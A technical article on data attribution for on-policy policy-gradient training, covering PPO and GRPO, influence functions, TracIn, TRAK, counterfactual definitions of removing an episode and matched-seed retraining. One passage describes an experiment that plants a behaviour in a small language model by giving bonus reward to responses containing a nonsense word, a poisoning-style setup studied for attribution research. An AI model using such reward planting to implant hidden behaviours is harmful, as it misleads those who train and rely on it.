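# Data attribution for on-policy policy-gradient training: estimating how single episodes shaped a policy

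## Policy-gradient training and data attribution on fixed datasets

Data attribution estimates how much a piece of training data changed a trained model. Researchers use it to explain single predictions, find mislabelled examples and choose better training data. Most of its methods come from supervised learning, where developers fit a model to a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, receives rewards for its actions and changes to earn more. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current version of the model, or a very recent one, generates the data for each update, so the dataset does not exist before training starts. Developers train robot controllers, game-playing programs and large language models this way.

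The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run of the policy, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one prompt with one sampled response.

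### How a training round works

Training alternates between collecting data and learning from them. Each round starts by running the policy for several episodes with its parameters frozen. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a typical algorithm stores at every step: the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability the policy gave that action, a value estimate and an advantage estimate. These records form the round's rollout buffer. An optimiser then takes several gradient steps on minibatches, which are small batches from the buffer, and the updated policy fills a new buffer in the next round.

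The gradient steps follow the policy-gradient formula. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action did than the policy's average from that state. The update raises the probability of actions that did better than average and lowers the probability of those that did worse, with larger advantages in either direction having a larger effect. Raw rewards would be a noisier signal.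 If every response to a prompt earned between 90 and 100 points, raw rewards would increase the probability of all of them, while advantages increase it only for the better ones.

Collecting episodes is expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one buffer. Schulman and colleagues found that doing so with the plain formula often produced "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the policy with the version that collected the data. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the ratio of two probabilities of the same action: the one that the policy gives it now, divided by the one that it gave at collection. PPO maximises

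$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ as long as $\rho_t$ lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer of these two limits. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with a positive advantage that had probability 0.10 at collection. The objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 and no further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

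Clipping matters for attribution because it can remove a record's contribution to the gradient. The gradient in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) includes a factor that is zero once the ratio has left the interval in the direction the advantage favours. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for example because a good action has become less likely, the factor stays at one and the record still contributes. A record can therefore affect the early gradient steps of a round but not the later ones.

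The advantages in PPO come from a critic, a second model $V(s)$ that predicts the return still to come from a state. At each step the critic's error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the present one. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The advantage adds up these errors over the rest of the recorded stretch, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, and the setting $\lambda$ decides how quickly later errors fade from the sum. The critic trains alongside the policy by minimising its squared prediction error. So a record in the buffer teaches the critic as well as the policy, and its own advantage is only as good as the critic was when the round began.

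For language models the critic is a burden. It is usually about as large as the policy, and since the reward tends to arrive only at the last token, good predictions at every earlier token are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage:

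$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

These advantages go into a clipped objective of the PPO kind. Write $c_{i,t}$ for PPO's clipped term, the minimum inside $L^{\text{CLIP}}$, at token $t$ of response $i$, and $|o_i|$ for the number of tokens in that response. GRPO maximises an average over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

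$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\left(c_{i,t} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right)\right].$$

The last term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from; $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling. Every ratio therefore equals one at the update, so clipping has no effect, and apart from the penalty the step is the plain policy gradient with group-relative advantages. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

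The group mean makes it hard to isolate one response's effect, because each response's advantage depends on the rewards of the others. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their advantages are about 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Deleting one wrong response changes these values to 1.41 and −0.71, so the remaining three responses push the policy differently even though they are the same as before. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives this dependence as its reason for attributing PPO training instead of GRPO training. With a critic, one can treat the advantages as constants and each episode's gradient as independent of the other episodes. This is still an approximation, because common PPO implementations normalise advantages across a batch.

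### Attribution when the dataset is fixed

In supervised learning the problem has a clean statement. There are $n$ training examples, and training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Somebody picks a target function $f$, the measured quantity whose change is to be explained, such as the log-probability that the model gives to one answer. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is

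$$f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-z}),$$

the target after normal training minus the target after training on everything except $z$. A positive value means that $z$ raised the target. The definition is easy to state and ruinous to compute for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, worked with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, which would mean 55,000 further training runs.

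They took their shortcut, the influence function, from robust statistics. Instead of deleting $z$, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and see where the minimum moves. At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero. The extra weight adds $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ to that gradient, and the parameters must shift until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian $H$ holds: the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. To first order the shift is $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ per unit of weight. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule carries the shift over to the target:

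$$f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The estimate multiplies the target's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example's gradient. The two gradients measure whether learning from $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that helps the target. The inverse Hessian gives $z$ less influence in directions where moving the parameters would raise the other examples' loss a lot, and more where it would barely change their loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the loss gradient. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits it, so its scores have the opposite sign.

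The derivation assumes that the dataset is fixed apart from the one change of weight, that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, and that the parameters are at its only minimum. When these assumptions hold, the approximation is good. For a logistic regression on the digit images, Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual changes for the 500 most influential training points and found a close match. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang argued that the scores are still informative in this case, but when Park and colleagues checked influence-function estimates against networks retrained on random subsets of the data, the estimates predicted the results poorly.

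TracIn gives up the optimum altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single gradient step. If step $t$ uses example $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the parameters change by

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the target as a straight line over so short a distance, gives

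$$f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t) \approx \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) = -\eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

Summing over all the steps that used $z$, and dividing by the minibatch size $b$ because each example supplies only that share of a step, yields

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),$$

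with $B_t$ the minibatch at step $t$. The original formula has no minus sign, since its target is a test loss and a positive score there means that the loss fell. In reinforcement learning the optimiser climbs an objective instead of descending a loss, and the minus disappears for that reason; *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) rewrites the derivation with the positive sign for a policy. Either way the core is a dot product of two gradients. If the push from the training example points the same way as the direction that raises the target, the score is positive.

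The Taylor approximation is accurate for single steps. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in test loss at each update. This is little evidence about what would happen if $z$ were missing from the start. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that earlier methods define influence by a change to the training set, while TracIn keeps the set fixed and follows the parameters over time. For example, if a dataset holds two copies of an important example, deleting one may change almost nothing, giving it a leave-one-out effect near zero, yet TracIn gives both copies credit. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn. That is reasonable for explaining how a model came to be as it is, but the leave-one-out effect is more useful for deciding what to delete.

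Computing every term would require replaying the whole run, so in practice people sum the dot products only at checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters. This version assumes that training visits every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using gradients from a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

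TRAK (Park et al.) approximates a network as linear around its final parameters and uses a random projection to reduce the dimension of each example's gradient. It then estimates the effect of leaving out each example with a known formula for logistic regression, and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data. On image and text classifiers, TRAK predicted the outcome of retraining about as well as a method that needs over a hundred times the computation.

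### The two routes of influence in on-policy training

All of these methods assume that perturbing a training example leaves the later training data unchanged, a premise that *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) spells out. This assumption fails in on-policy training, where an episode affects the final policy in two ways. Its gradient moves the parameters from which all later updates start. The moved parameters also define the policy that generates the next episodes, so the later data change too. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the influence that passes through later updates the optimization effect and the part that passes through later data the sampling effect.

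A two-armed bandit shows both effects. The policy is one number, the probability of pulling arm 1, and it starts at 0.5. The first pull is of arm 1 and gives a reward of 1. Under the update rule that Rege uses, with a learning rate of 0.5, the probability rises to about 0.73, which is the direct effect on the parameter. The update also affects the second record, which is now a pull of arm 1 with probability 0.73 instead of 0.5. In a fixed dataset, the first update would not change the second record.

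It is less clear how much the route through later data matters in practice. Hu and colleagues argue, but did not measure, that ignoring it could produce errors that compound exponentially over rounds. Liu and colleagues tested scores with and without the sampling effect on two simulated-robot tasks and found them almost equally accurate, but only over two training rounds. Whatever the size of its effect, this route violates a different assumption in each of the fixed-dataset methods.

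Leave-one-out retraining removes an example $z$ and retrains on the rest of the data. In a fixed dataset, the other $n-1$ examples stay the same whatever the model does. In on-policy training, later episodes depend on what the policy has already learned. Some of them would not have occurred if the policy had not learned from $z$, and others would have occurred in their place. "Removing an episode" therefore has more than one meaning, depending on what happens to the later data.

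The influence function assumes a fixed objective. Its Hessian describes one loss over one dataset, and its derivation starts at that loss's minimum. In on-policy training, each round has its own buffer and therefore its own objective. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* that there is also no fixed validation set on which to define the target. Even if longer training brought the policy to a point where its updates vanish, the formula would still leave out how a change in the policy changes the data.

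TracIn transfers better to on-policy training, because it doesn't assume the model is at an optimum and the Taylor expansion of a step is valid wherever the batch came from. But it credits the change at each step entirely to the examples in that step's batch, which is reasonable when those examples would have been in the dataset anyway. In on-policy training, an episode in round 50 may exist only because of one in round 10, and TracIn gives the earlier episode no credit for the later one's effect. The checkpoint version also assumes that every example is revisited between checkpoints, whereas an on-policy episode is normally used in only one round.

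Like the influence function, TRAK is derived for parameters that minimise a loss over fixed data. It also averages scores across models, which requires all the models to draw their training examples from the same pool. In on-policy training, each run generates its own episodes, so the three-hundredth episode of one run has no counterpart in another, and its score cannot be averaged across runs.

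## What removing one episode could mean

Someone could object that the leave-one-out effect has no meaning at all in on-policy training. The argument has three steps:

1. A leave-one-out effect compares training on all the data with training on the same data minus one item, so the rest of the data must stay the same.
2. In on-policy training the later episodes depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the item.
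3. So no "rest of the data" stays the same, and the comparison lacks its second half.

Hu and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that existing attribution methods cannot handle later data that depend on the policy. They rule out retraining for a different reason, which is that it takes too much computation. They limit attribution to a single round, where the buffer is fixed.

The second step is correct, but the first holds only if leave-one-out has to compare two datasets. It can also compare two training processes. We can stop the policy from learning from one episode, then let training continue under a stated rule. This intervention is meaningful whether or not the later data change. The effect of removing an episode can differ between rules, so it is underspecified until a rule is chosen.

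Supervised learning has a milder version of this problem. A deep network's final parameters depend on its random initial weights and the order of the examples, so a researcher who retrains without one example must decide whether to reuse that randomness or draw it again. Rege proves that if later data do not depend on the learner, holding them fixed is equivalent to generating them again. The fixed-dataset definition is then a special case of the on-policy ones.

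Rege separates three choices needed to define an attribution question: which unit to perturb, what happens to the later data, and which quantity to measure at the end. The second is the only one that doesn't arise with a fixed dataset.

### One intervention, several continuations

Divide a training run into rounds. In round $t$ the policy with parameters $\theta_t$ generates a buffer $D_t$ with the help of random numbers $u_t$, and the optimiser turns the two into new parameters:

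$$D_t = G(\theta_t, u_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t).$$

Suppose episode $z$ belongs to round $k$. Removing it means running that round's update with a weight of zero on $z$, which gives altered parameters $\theta'_{k+1}$. In Rege's version, a weight of one is normal training and a weight of zero means the learner observed the episode but did not learn from it. Both runs still collect $z$ and are identical up to the end of round $k$'s data collection. The definitions differ in where the altered run gets its later buffers $D'_t$.

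A run of two episodes is enough to distinguish the possible meanings of removing an episode. The policy chooses between actions A and B, and its only parameter, $\theta$, sets $P(A) = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Action A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. Each episode is one choice, followed by one policy-gradient step of size 1 that uses the raw reward in place of an advantage. Choosing A therefore raises $\theta$ by $1 - P(A)$, and choosing B leaves it unchanged. For each choice, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below $P(A)$.

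Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where $P(A)$ is 0.5, and the two draws are 0.3 and 0.6. The first draw is below 0.5, so it gives A, which raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and $P(A)$ to 0.622. The second draw is below 0.622, so it gives A again, and $P(A)$ ends at 0.706. How much of the increase in $P(A)$ is due to the first episode?

The simplest definition, **one-round removal**, compares $f(\theta_{k+1})$ with $f(\theta'_{k+1})$, which here gives 0.622 − 0.5 = 0.122. It measures the episode's effect on the policy at the end of the round that used it. No later data are involved, so there is no question of how to treat them. The effect may not last, though. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over one round but were beneficial over several.

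The **replay counterfactual** trains the altered run to the end on the recorded buffers, so $D'_t = D_t$. In the example, the second episode is still a choice of A, and the altered run ends at 0.622 instead of 0.706, which gives an influence of 0.084. This is smaller than the one-round value because the second update now starts from a less trained policy, so it raises $\theta$ by 0.5 instead of 0.378 and offsets part of the effect of the removal.

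*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity replay-LOO and uses it to isolate the optimization effect. It is the right quantity for someone who plans to retrain on the same recorded buffers without certain episodes. The paper selects data this way, with no new interaction with the environment. Replay-LOO is less convincing as an account of what would have happened without the episode, because the altered policy learns from episodes that a different policy generated.

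In the **re-simulation counterfactual**, the altered policy generates its own episodes using the same random numbers, so $D'_t = G(\theta'_t, u_t)$. When the altered run reaches its second choice, $P(A)$ is still 0.5, so the draw of 0.6 now gives B. B earns no reward, so there is no update and $P(A)$ ends at 0.5. The first episode's influence is 0.206, which includes the effect of its own update and the effect of making the second success possible.

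This version compares the actual run with one that used the same random numbers, so it suits the question of how a particular policy came about. But the result depends on the exact values of those numbers, which the episodes do not record. If the second draw had been 0.4, the recorded episodes would be identical, but the altered run would also have chosen A and the influence would be 0.084. The result also depends on how the program turns random numbers into actions. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and two sampling routines that use the same token probabilities can still pick different tokens after those probabilities shift.

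Re-simulation with **fresh randomness** removes this dependence by averaging over everything that could follow:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{T+1}) \mid D_{1:k}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta'_{T+1}) \mid D_{1:k}\right],$$

where $T$ is the last round and $D_{1:k}$ stands for the buffers up to and including round $k$. With the first update in place, the second choice is A with probability 0.622, ending at 0.706, and otherwise B, ending at 0.622. Without it, A and B are equally likely and the run ends at 0.622 or 0.5. The two averages differ by 0.113. Both sides need the average: subtracting the altered run's average from the recorded 0.706 would give 0.145 and credit the first episode with the luck of the second draw. Averaging the same-draws effect over all possible second draws also gives 0.113, so sharing the draws changes the scatter of single comparisons and not their mean.

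Rege proposes this average as the main target and calls it conditional intervention. What it measures depends on how much of the training history one conditions on. Conditioning on the full history fixes the later randomness, which gives the same result as replay. Conditioning only on the history before round $k$ leaves the episode itself unspecified, so it gives the average influence of whatever episode might have occurred in its place. Conditioning on the history through round $k$ gives the expected effect of this particular episode from the moment training used it. This version is the most useful for deciding which kinds of episode to learn from in other runs, because their randomness will differ from this run's.

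Rege's decomposition splits the average into two parts. The first is the replay effect averaged over the futures that the original run could have had, and the second is a correction for the change in how likely those futures are. In the example, the first part is 0.098 and the correction is 0.015. The correction can be large, and Rege gives a bandit in which the effects of replay and conditional intervention have opposite signs. Replay results alone are not enough to calculate the correction, even if we have them for every possible future and know the original probabilities of those futures. This information shows how the learner would react to any given data, but not how often the altered learner would collect that data.

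Rege identifies one favourable case, in which the policy affects later data only through action probabilities that the researcher knows. The researcher can then reweight the recorded futures by how much more or less likely the altered policy makes them, as long as the original policy could have produced everything the altered one might do. This roughly describes a language model that answers prompts from a fixed list and receives its reward from a fixed program, but not a policy acting in an environment whose response to it is unknown.

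### Down-weighting, replacement and averages over subsets

Instead of removing an episode, one can make its weight $w$ slightly smaller and ask how fast the result changes. This **infinitesimal down-weighting** is what influence functions compute, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes full removal as a finite step along the same path of changing weights. Taking the derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$ keeps the sign convention that a positive influence raised the target. For the two-episode run it gives:

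| Later episodes | Full removal | Change per unit of weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (one round) | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| As recorded | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Generated anew, same draws | 0.206 | 0.079 |
| Generated anew, averaged | 0.113 | 0.104 |

Three of the derivatives are close to the effect of full removal. The exception arises because the second choice switches abruptly from A to B. A slightly smaller first update still leaves $P(A)$ above 0.6, so the second choice remains A and the derivative is the same as under replay. The second choice becomes B only when the weight falls below 0.81, and the final $P(A)$ then drops abruptly from 0.69 to 0.60. A first-order method meant to account for changes in sampling therefore has to differentiate the averaged quantity, as the RL-IF estimator does.

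Another option is **replacement**, which substitutes a fresh episode from the same policy for the old one and averages over the possible replacements. The replacement for the first episode is equally likely to be another A, which changes nothing, or a B, which has the same effect as removal. The one-round influence is therefore 0.061, half the value for removal.

Replacement measures how much it mattered that the policy produced this episode rather than another possible one. Its scores average to zero over the episodes the policy could have produced, so an unlucky episode gets a negative score even if it caused no update. If the first choice had been B, removal would give the episode an influence of exactly zero, because the policy would have learned nothing from it. Replacement would give it −0.061, because the policy would have learned something from a typical draw. Removal is better for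 finding the episodes that changed the parameters, while replacement is better for separating the role of chance from the role of the policy that made the episode likely.

All of these definitions take one episode out while every other episode keeps its weight. The **Shapley value**, which comes from the theory of how to share a joint gain among the members of a group, averages over all the smaller collections to which one could add the episode. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* gives the formula for $n$ training items as

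$$\phi(z_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z_i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S \cup \{z_i\}) - V(S)\right],$$

where $V(S)$ is the value of the target after training only on the subset $S$. Under the replay rule, training on neither episode leaves $P(A)$ at 0.5, training on either one gives 0.622, and training on both gives 0.706. Each episode's Shapley value is 0.103, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.206. The two replay effects add up to only 0.168, because each episode partly makes up for the absence of the other.

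The Shapley value is suitable for dividing the total change among the episodes, but it requires a training run for every subset of episodes, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional episode. One also still has to choose whether to keep later episodes as recorded or have the policy generate them anew. If the policy generates them anew, a run without the first episode might never produce the second. To evaluate a subset that contains the second episode but not the first, one then has to insert the recorded episode by hand or redefine the subsets as sets of rounds in which learning is switched on.

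### Removal inside a batch

The two-episode run uses one episode per update. Real updates use many, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the removal changes the weights of the others. A minibatch step averages the gradients of $b$ items. Setting an item's weight to zero and still dividing by $b$ leaves the other items' contributions unchanged, while deleting the item and dividing by $b-1$ increases the weight of each remaining item, by about 1.6% in a minibatch of 64.

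The neighbours matter far more in GRPO, where the rewards in a group determine every response's advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that, with binary rewards, each correct response in a group of $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong responses has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success therefore has an advantage of $\sqrt{3/1} \approx 1.73$.

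If we remove the success and recompute the advantages, the three remaining responses all have a reward of 0. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes exactly zero gradient. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, observes the same in a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. A KL penalty would still pull the policy towards the reference model, but the part of the gradient that depends on the rewards would be zero.

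Write $\psi_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, averaged over its tokens. When GRPO makes one update per round, this group contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1.73\,\psi_1 - 0.58\,\psi_2 - 0.58\,\psi_3 - 0.58\,\psi_4\right).$$

Removing the success and recomputing the advantages deletes the whole expression. The success gets credit for making its own text more likely and for making the three failures less likely. Removing it has the same effect as removing the prompt from that round.

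The alternative is to keep the recorded advantages. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats GRPO data this way, as a dataset of responses that each keep the advantage they received in their group. Removing the success then removes only the term $0.43\,\psi_1$, and the failures still push the policy away from themselves.

Keeping the remaining responses' advantages unchanged isolates the removed response's own gradient, which is what most attribution scores measure. But GRPO would not have produced the altered run, since the advantages in a group normally sum to zero and here they sum to −1.73. Recomputing the advantages corresponds to a run in which the policy sampled only three responses to this prompt, which is also artificial if every other group has four. Replacing the response with a new sample keeps the group at its normal size. If the policy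 solves the problem a quarter of the time, the new response succeeds in a quarter of cases, and in the rest the group has four failures and no reward-driven update.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* prefers PPO to GRPO because of this coupling between responses. Its filtering method, I-PPO, scores an episode by the dot product of its gradient with a gradient computed on validation examples, so it needs a gradient that belongs to one episode alone. If removing a response also changes its peers' gradients, the response's own gradient accounts for only part of the effect of removing it.

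The argument holds when advantages are recomputed after an episode is removed, most clearly in a group with a single success. It is a weaker reason to avoid GRPO altogether. I-PPO has to hold PPO's advantages constant because normalisation couples the episodes of a batch. If GRPO's advantages are also held constant, each response's gradient is as separate from the others as in PPO. When advantages are recomputed, the two methods differ in how much removing one episode changes the other advantages. I-PPO's experiments use buffers of 512 episodes and eight responses per prompt. Removing one episode would barely change a normalisation over the whole buffer, but it can greatly change the advantages of the other seven responses in a GRPO group.

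Whether retraining recomputes the advantages also matters when removing larger sets. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a small language model by giving a bonus reward to some of the responses that contained a nonsense word. In an early version of the experiment, retraining without the boosted responses lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses changed nothing. This is good evidence that the boosted set mattered. But the bonus also creates reward differences within groups that might otherwise have had none, so if retraining recomputes the advantages, removing a boosted response can also cancel the updates from other responses in its group. The measured drop would then include the effect of losing those updates as well as the boosted response's own.

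### RL-LOO

The most explicit definition so far of where in PPO training the removal takes place is RL-LOO, from Liu and colleagues. Its unit is one occurrence, meaning one sample in one particular minibatch. For a sample $z$ in minibatch $l$ of round $k$, and with positive values for data that raised the target,

$$\text{RL-LOO}^{(k,l)}(z) = f(\theta_{\text{final}}) - f(\theta_{\text{final}}^{-z}).$$

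The second term uses the parameters at the end of a run without this occurrence, "including the induced changes in future sampling". Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and also reverse the sign of their target, so their scores are the same. The target, a substitute for expected return, is the sum of the log-probabilities of actions in the final policy's episodes, each weighted by the action's advantage. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the advantages are exact and the parameters change little, RL-LOO approximates how much the final policy's expected return would fall without the occurrence.

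An occurrence is much smaller than an episode. In the settings for BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, PPO passes over each buffer ten times, so every recorded step has ten occurrences and an episode of 500 steps has 5,000. Removing one occurrence leaves the other 4,999 and the round's remaining minibatches unchanged, and the altered policy first collects its own data in the next round. Removing the whole episode means removing all its occurrences together, and their separate effects add up to the joint effect only to first order.

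Clipping would complicate the sum further, because removing an early use of a record can make a later, clipped use contribute to the gradient again. Liu and colleagues mainly use a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, because the abrupt change at the clipping limit does not suit their first-order approximation.

After the removal, the altered run generates new episodes, but the definition of RL-LOO does not specify whether it reuses the original random numbers, draws new ones once or averages over many draws. Rege's earlier definition does specify this, but for a simpler model with one interaction per update and no minibatches. In practice, Liu and colleagues average. On two simulated-robot tasks, they removed random sets of samples and retrained 32 times for each set with newly sampled episodes. On FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, they used 256 retraining runs to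 estimate the effects of single removals. Another test held the later episodes fixed and so measured the replay counterfactual. Agreement in that test shows how well a score predicts retraining on recorded data, but it is not evidence that the score captures an episode's effect on later data.

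## Measuring the effect by retraining with matched random seeds

Retraining can measure any of these effects without the approximations behind attribution scores. To measure the average effect of an episode $z$ from round $k$, a researcher first saves the policy, the critic, the optimiser's internal values and the buffer once round $k$'s buffer is complete. Two runs then start from this copy. One performs the round's update as usual, and the other gives $z$ a weight of zero. Both continue to the last round, generating their own episodes, and the difference between their final target values is one measurement. The researcher repeats the pair $n$ times with new random numbers and averages the differences to estimate the effect. The standard error of this estimate is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single difference.

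The effect is usually much smaller than $s$, because one episode is a small part of one update among hundreds, while chance affects every later episode. Liu and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio of single records as extremely low for this reason. Language models have the same problem. Three of Nautiyal's training runs with identical settings ended with a planted behaviour at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.3. If one episode had raised that strength by 0.01, measuring its effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 7,200 pairs of independent runs.

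### Sharing the random numbers

A cheaper approach is to reduce $s$ by giving both runs of a pair the same random numbers. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers, and in training it amounts to coupling the seeds. If $X$ is the final target of the normal run and $Y$ that of the altered run, then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The covariance is zero when the runs are independent, but it is usually positive when they share random numbers, because a lucky draw tends to help both runs. A positive covariance makes the difference $X - Y$ vary less. The mean difference stays the same, because it equals the mean of $X$ minus the mean of $Y$ however we pair the runs.

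In the two-episode example, the first episode is a successful choice of A and the only remaining randomness is the second draw. Sharing that draw gives three possible outcomes:

| Second draw | Probability | Normal run ends at | Altered run ends at | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.622 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 to 0.622 | 0.122 | 0.706 | 0.500 | 0.206 |
| Above 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.122 |

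With shared draws, the differences average 0.113, with a standard deviation of 0.039. With independent draws, the standard deviation is 0.073, because chance can help the normal run in a pair and hurt the altered one. The number of pairs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so sharing the draws reduces that number by a factor of about 3.5. For a standard error of 0.01, it falls from 54 pairs to about 15.

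In a real training program, setting the same seed at the start of both runs is not enough to keep their random numbers matched. If the program takes all its random numbers from one stream and the altered policy writes a response three tokens longer, every later draw shifts by three places, and the runs no longer use the same numbers for the same choices. Each random number therefore has to be tied to a fixed position, such as token 40 of the second response to a given prompt in round 12. Deleting $z$ from the buffer also changes how the same seed shuffles the data into minibatches, but keeping $z$ with a weight of zero leaves the minibatches unchanged.

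### Coupling the choice of tokens

With two actions there is an obvious way to share a draw. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens there are several. **Inverse-CDF sampling** extends the rule from the example: it lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the draw. **Gumbel-max sampling** draws a separate noise value $g_i$ for each token $i$ and picks the token with the largest sum

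$$\log p_i + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability and $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Both methods pick each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. They differ in what happens when the probabilities change and the noise stays the same.

For example, suppose tokens X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the normal policy and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 under the altered one. Under inverse-CDF sampling, a draw of 0.65 picks Y from the normal policy, where Y's interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Y's interval in the altered policy runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the same draw picks Z, even though Y's probability has risen more than Z's. The result also depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. Gumbel-max sampling with the same noise cannot switch from Y to Z here. If Y had the largest sum of log-probability and noise under the normal policy,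 it still does under the altered one, because its log-probability has risen more than Z's and X's has fallen. Averaged over the noise, the two policies pick the same token 68% of the time with Gumbel-max sampling and 60% with inverse-CDF sampling.

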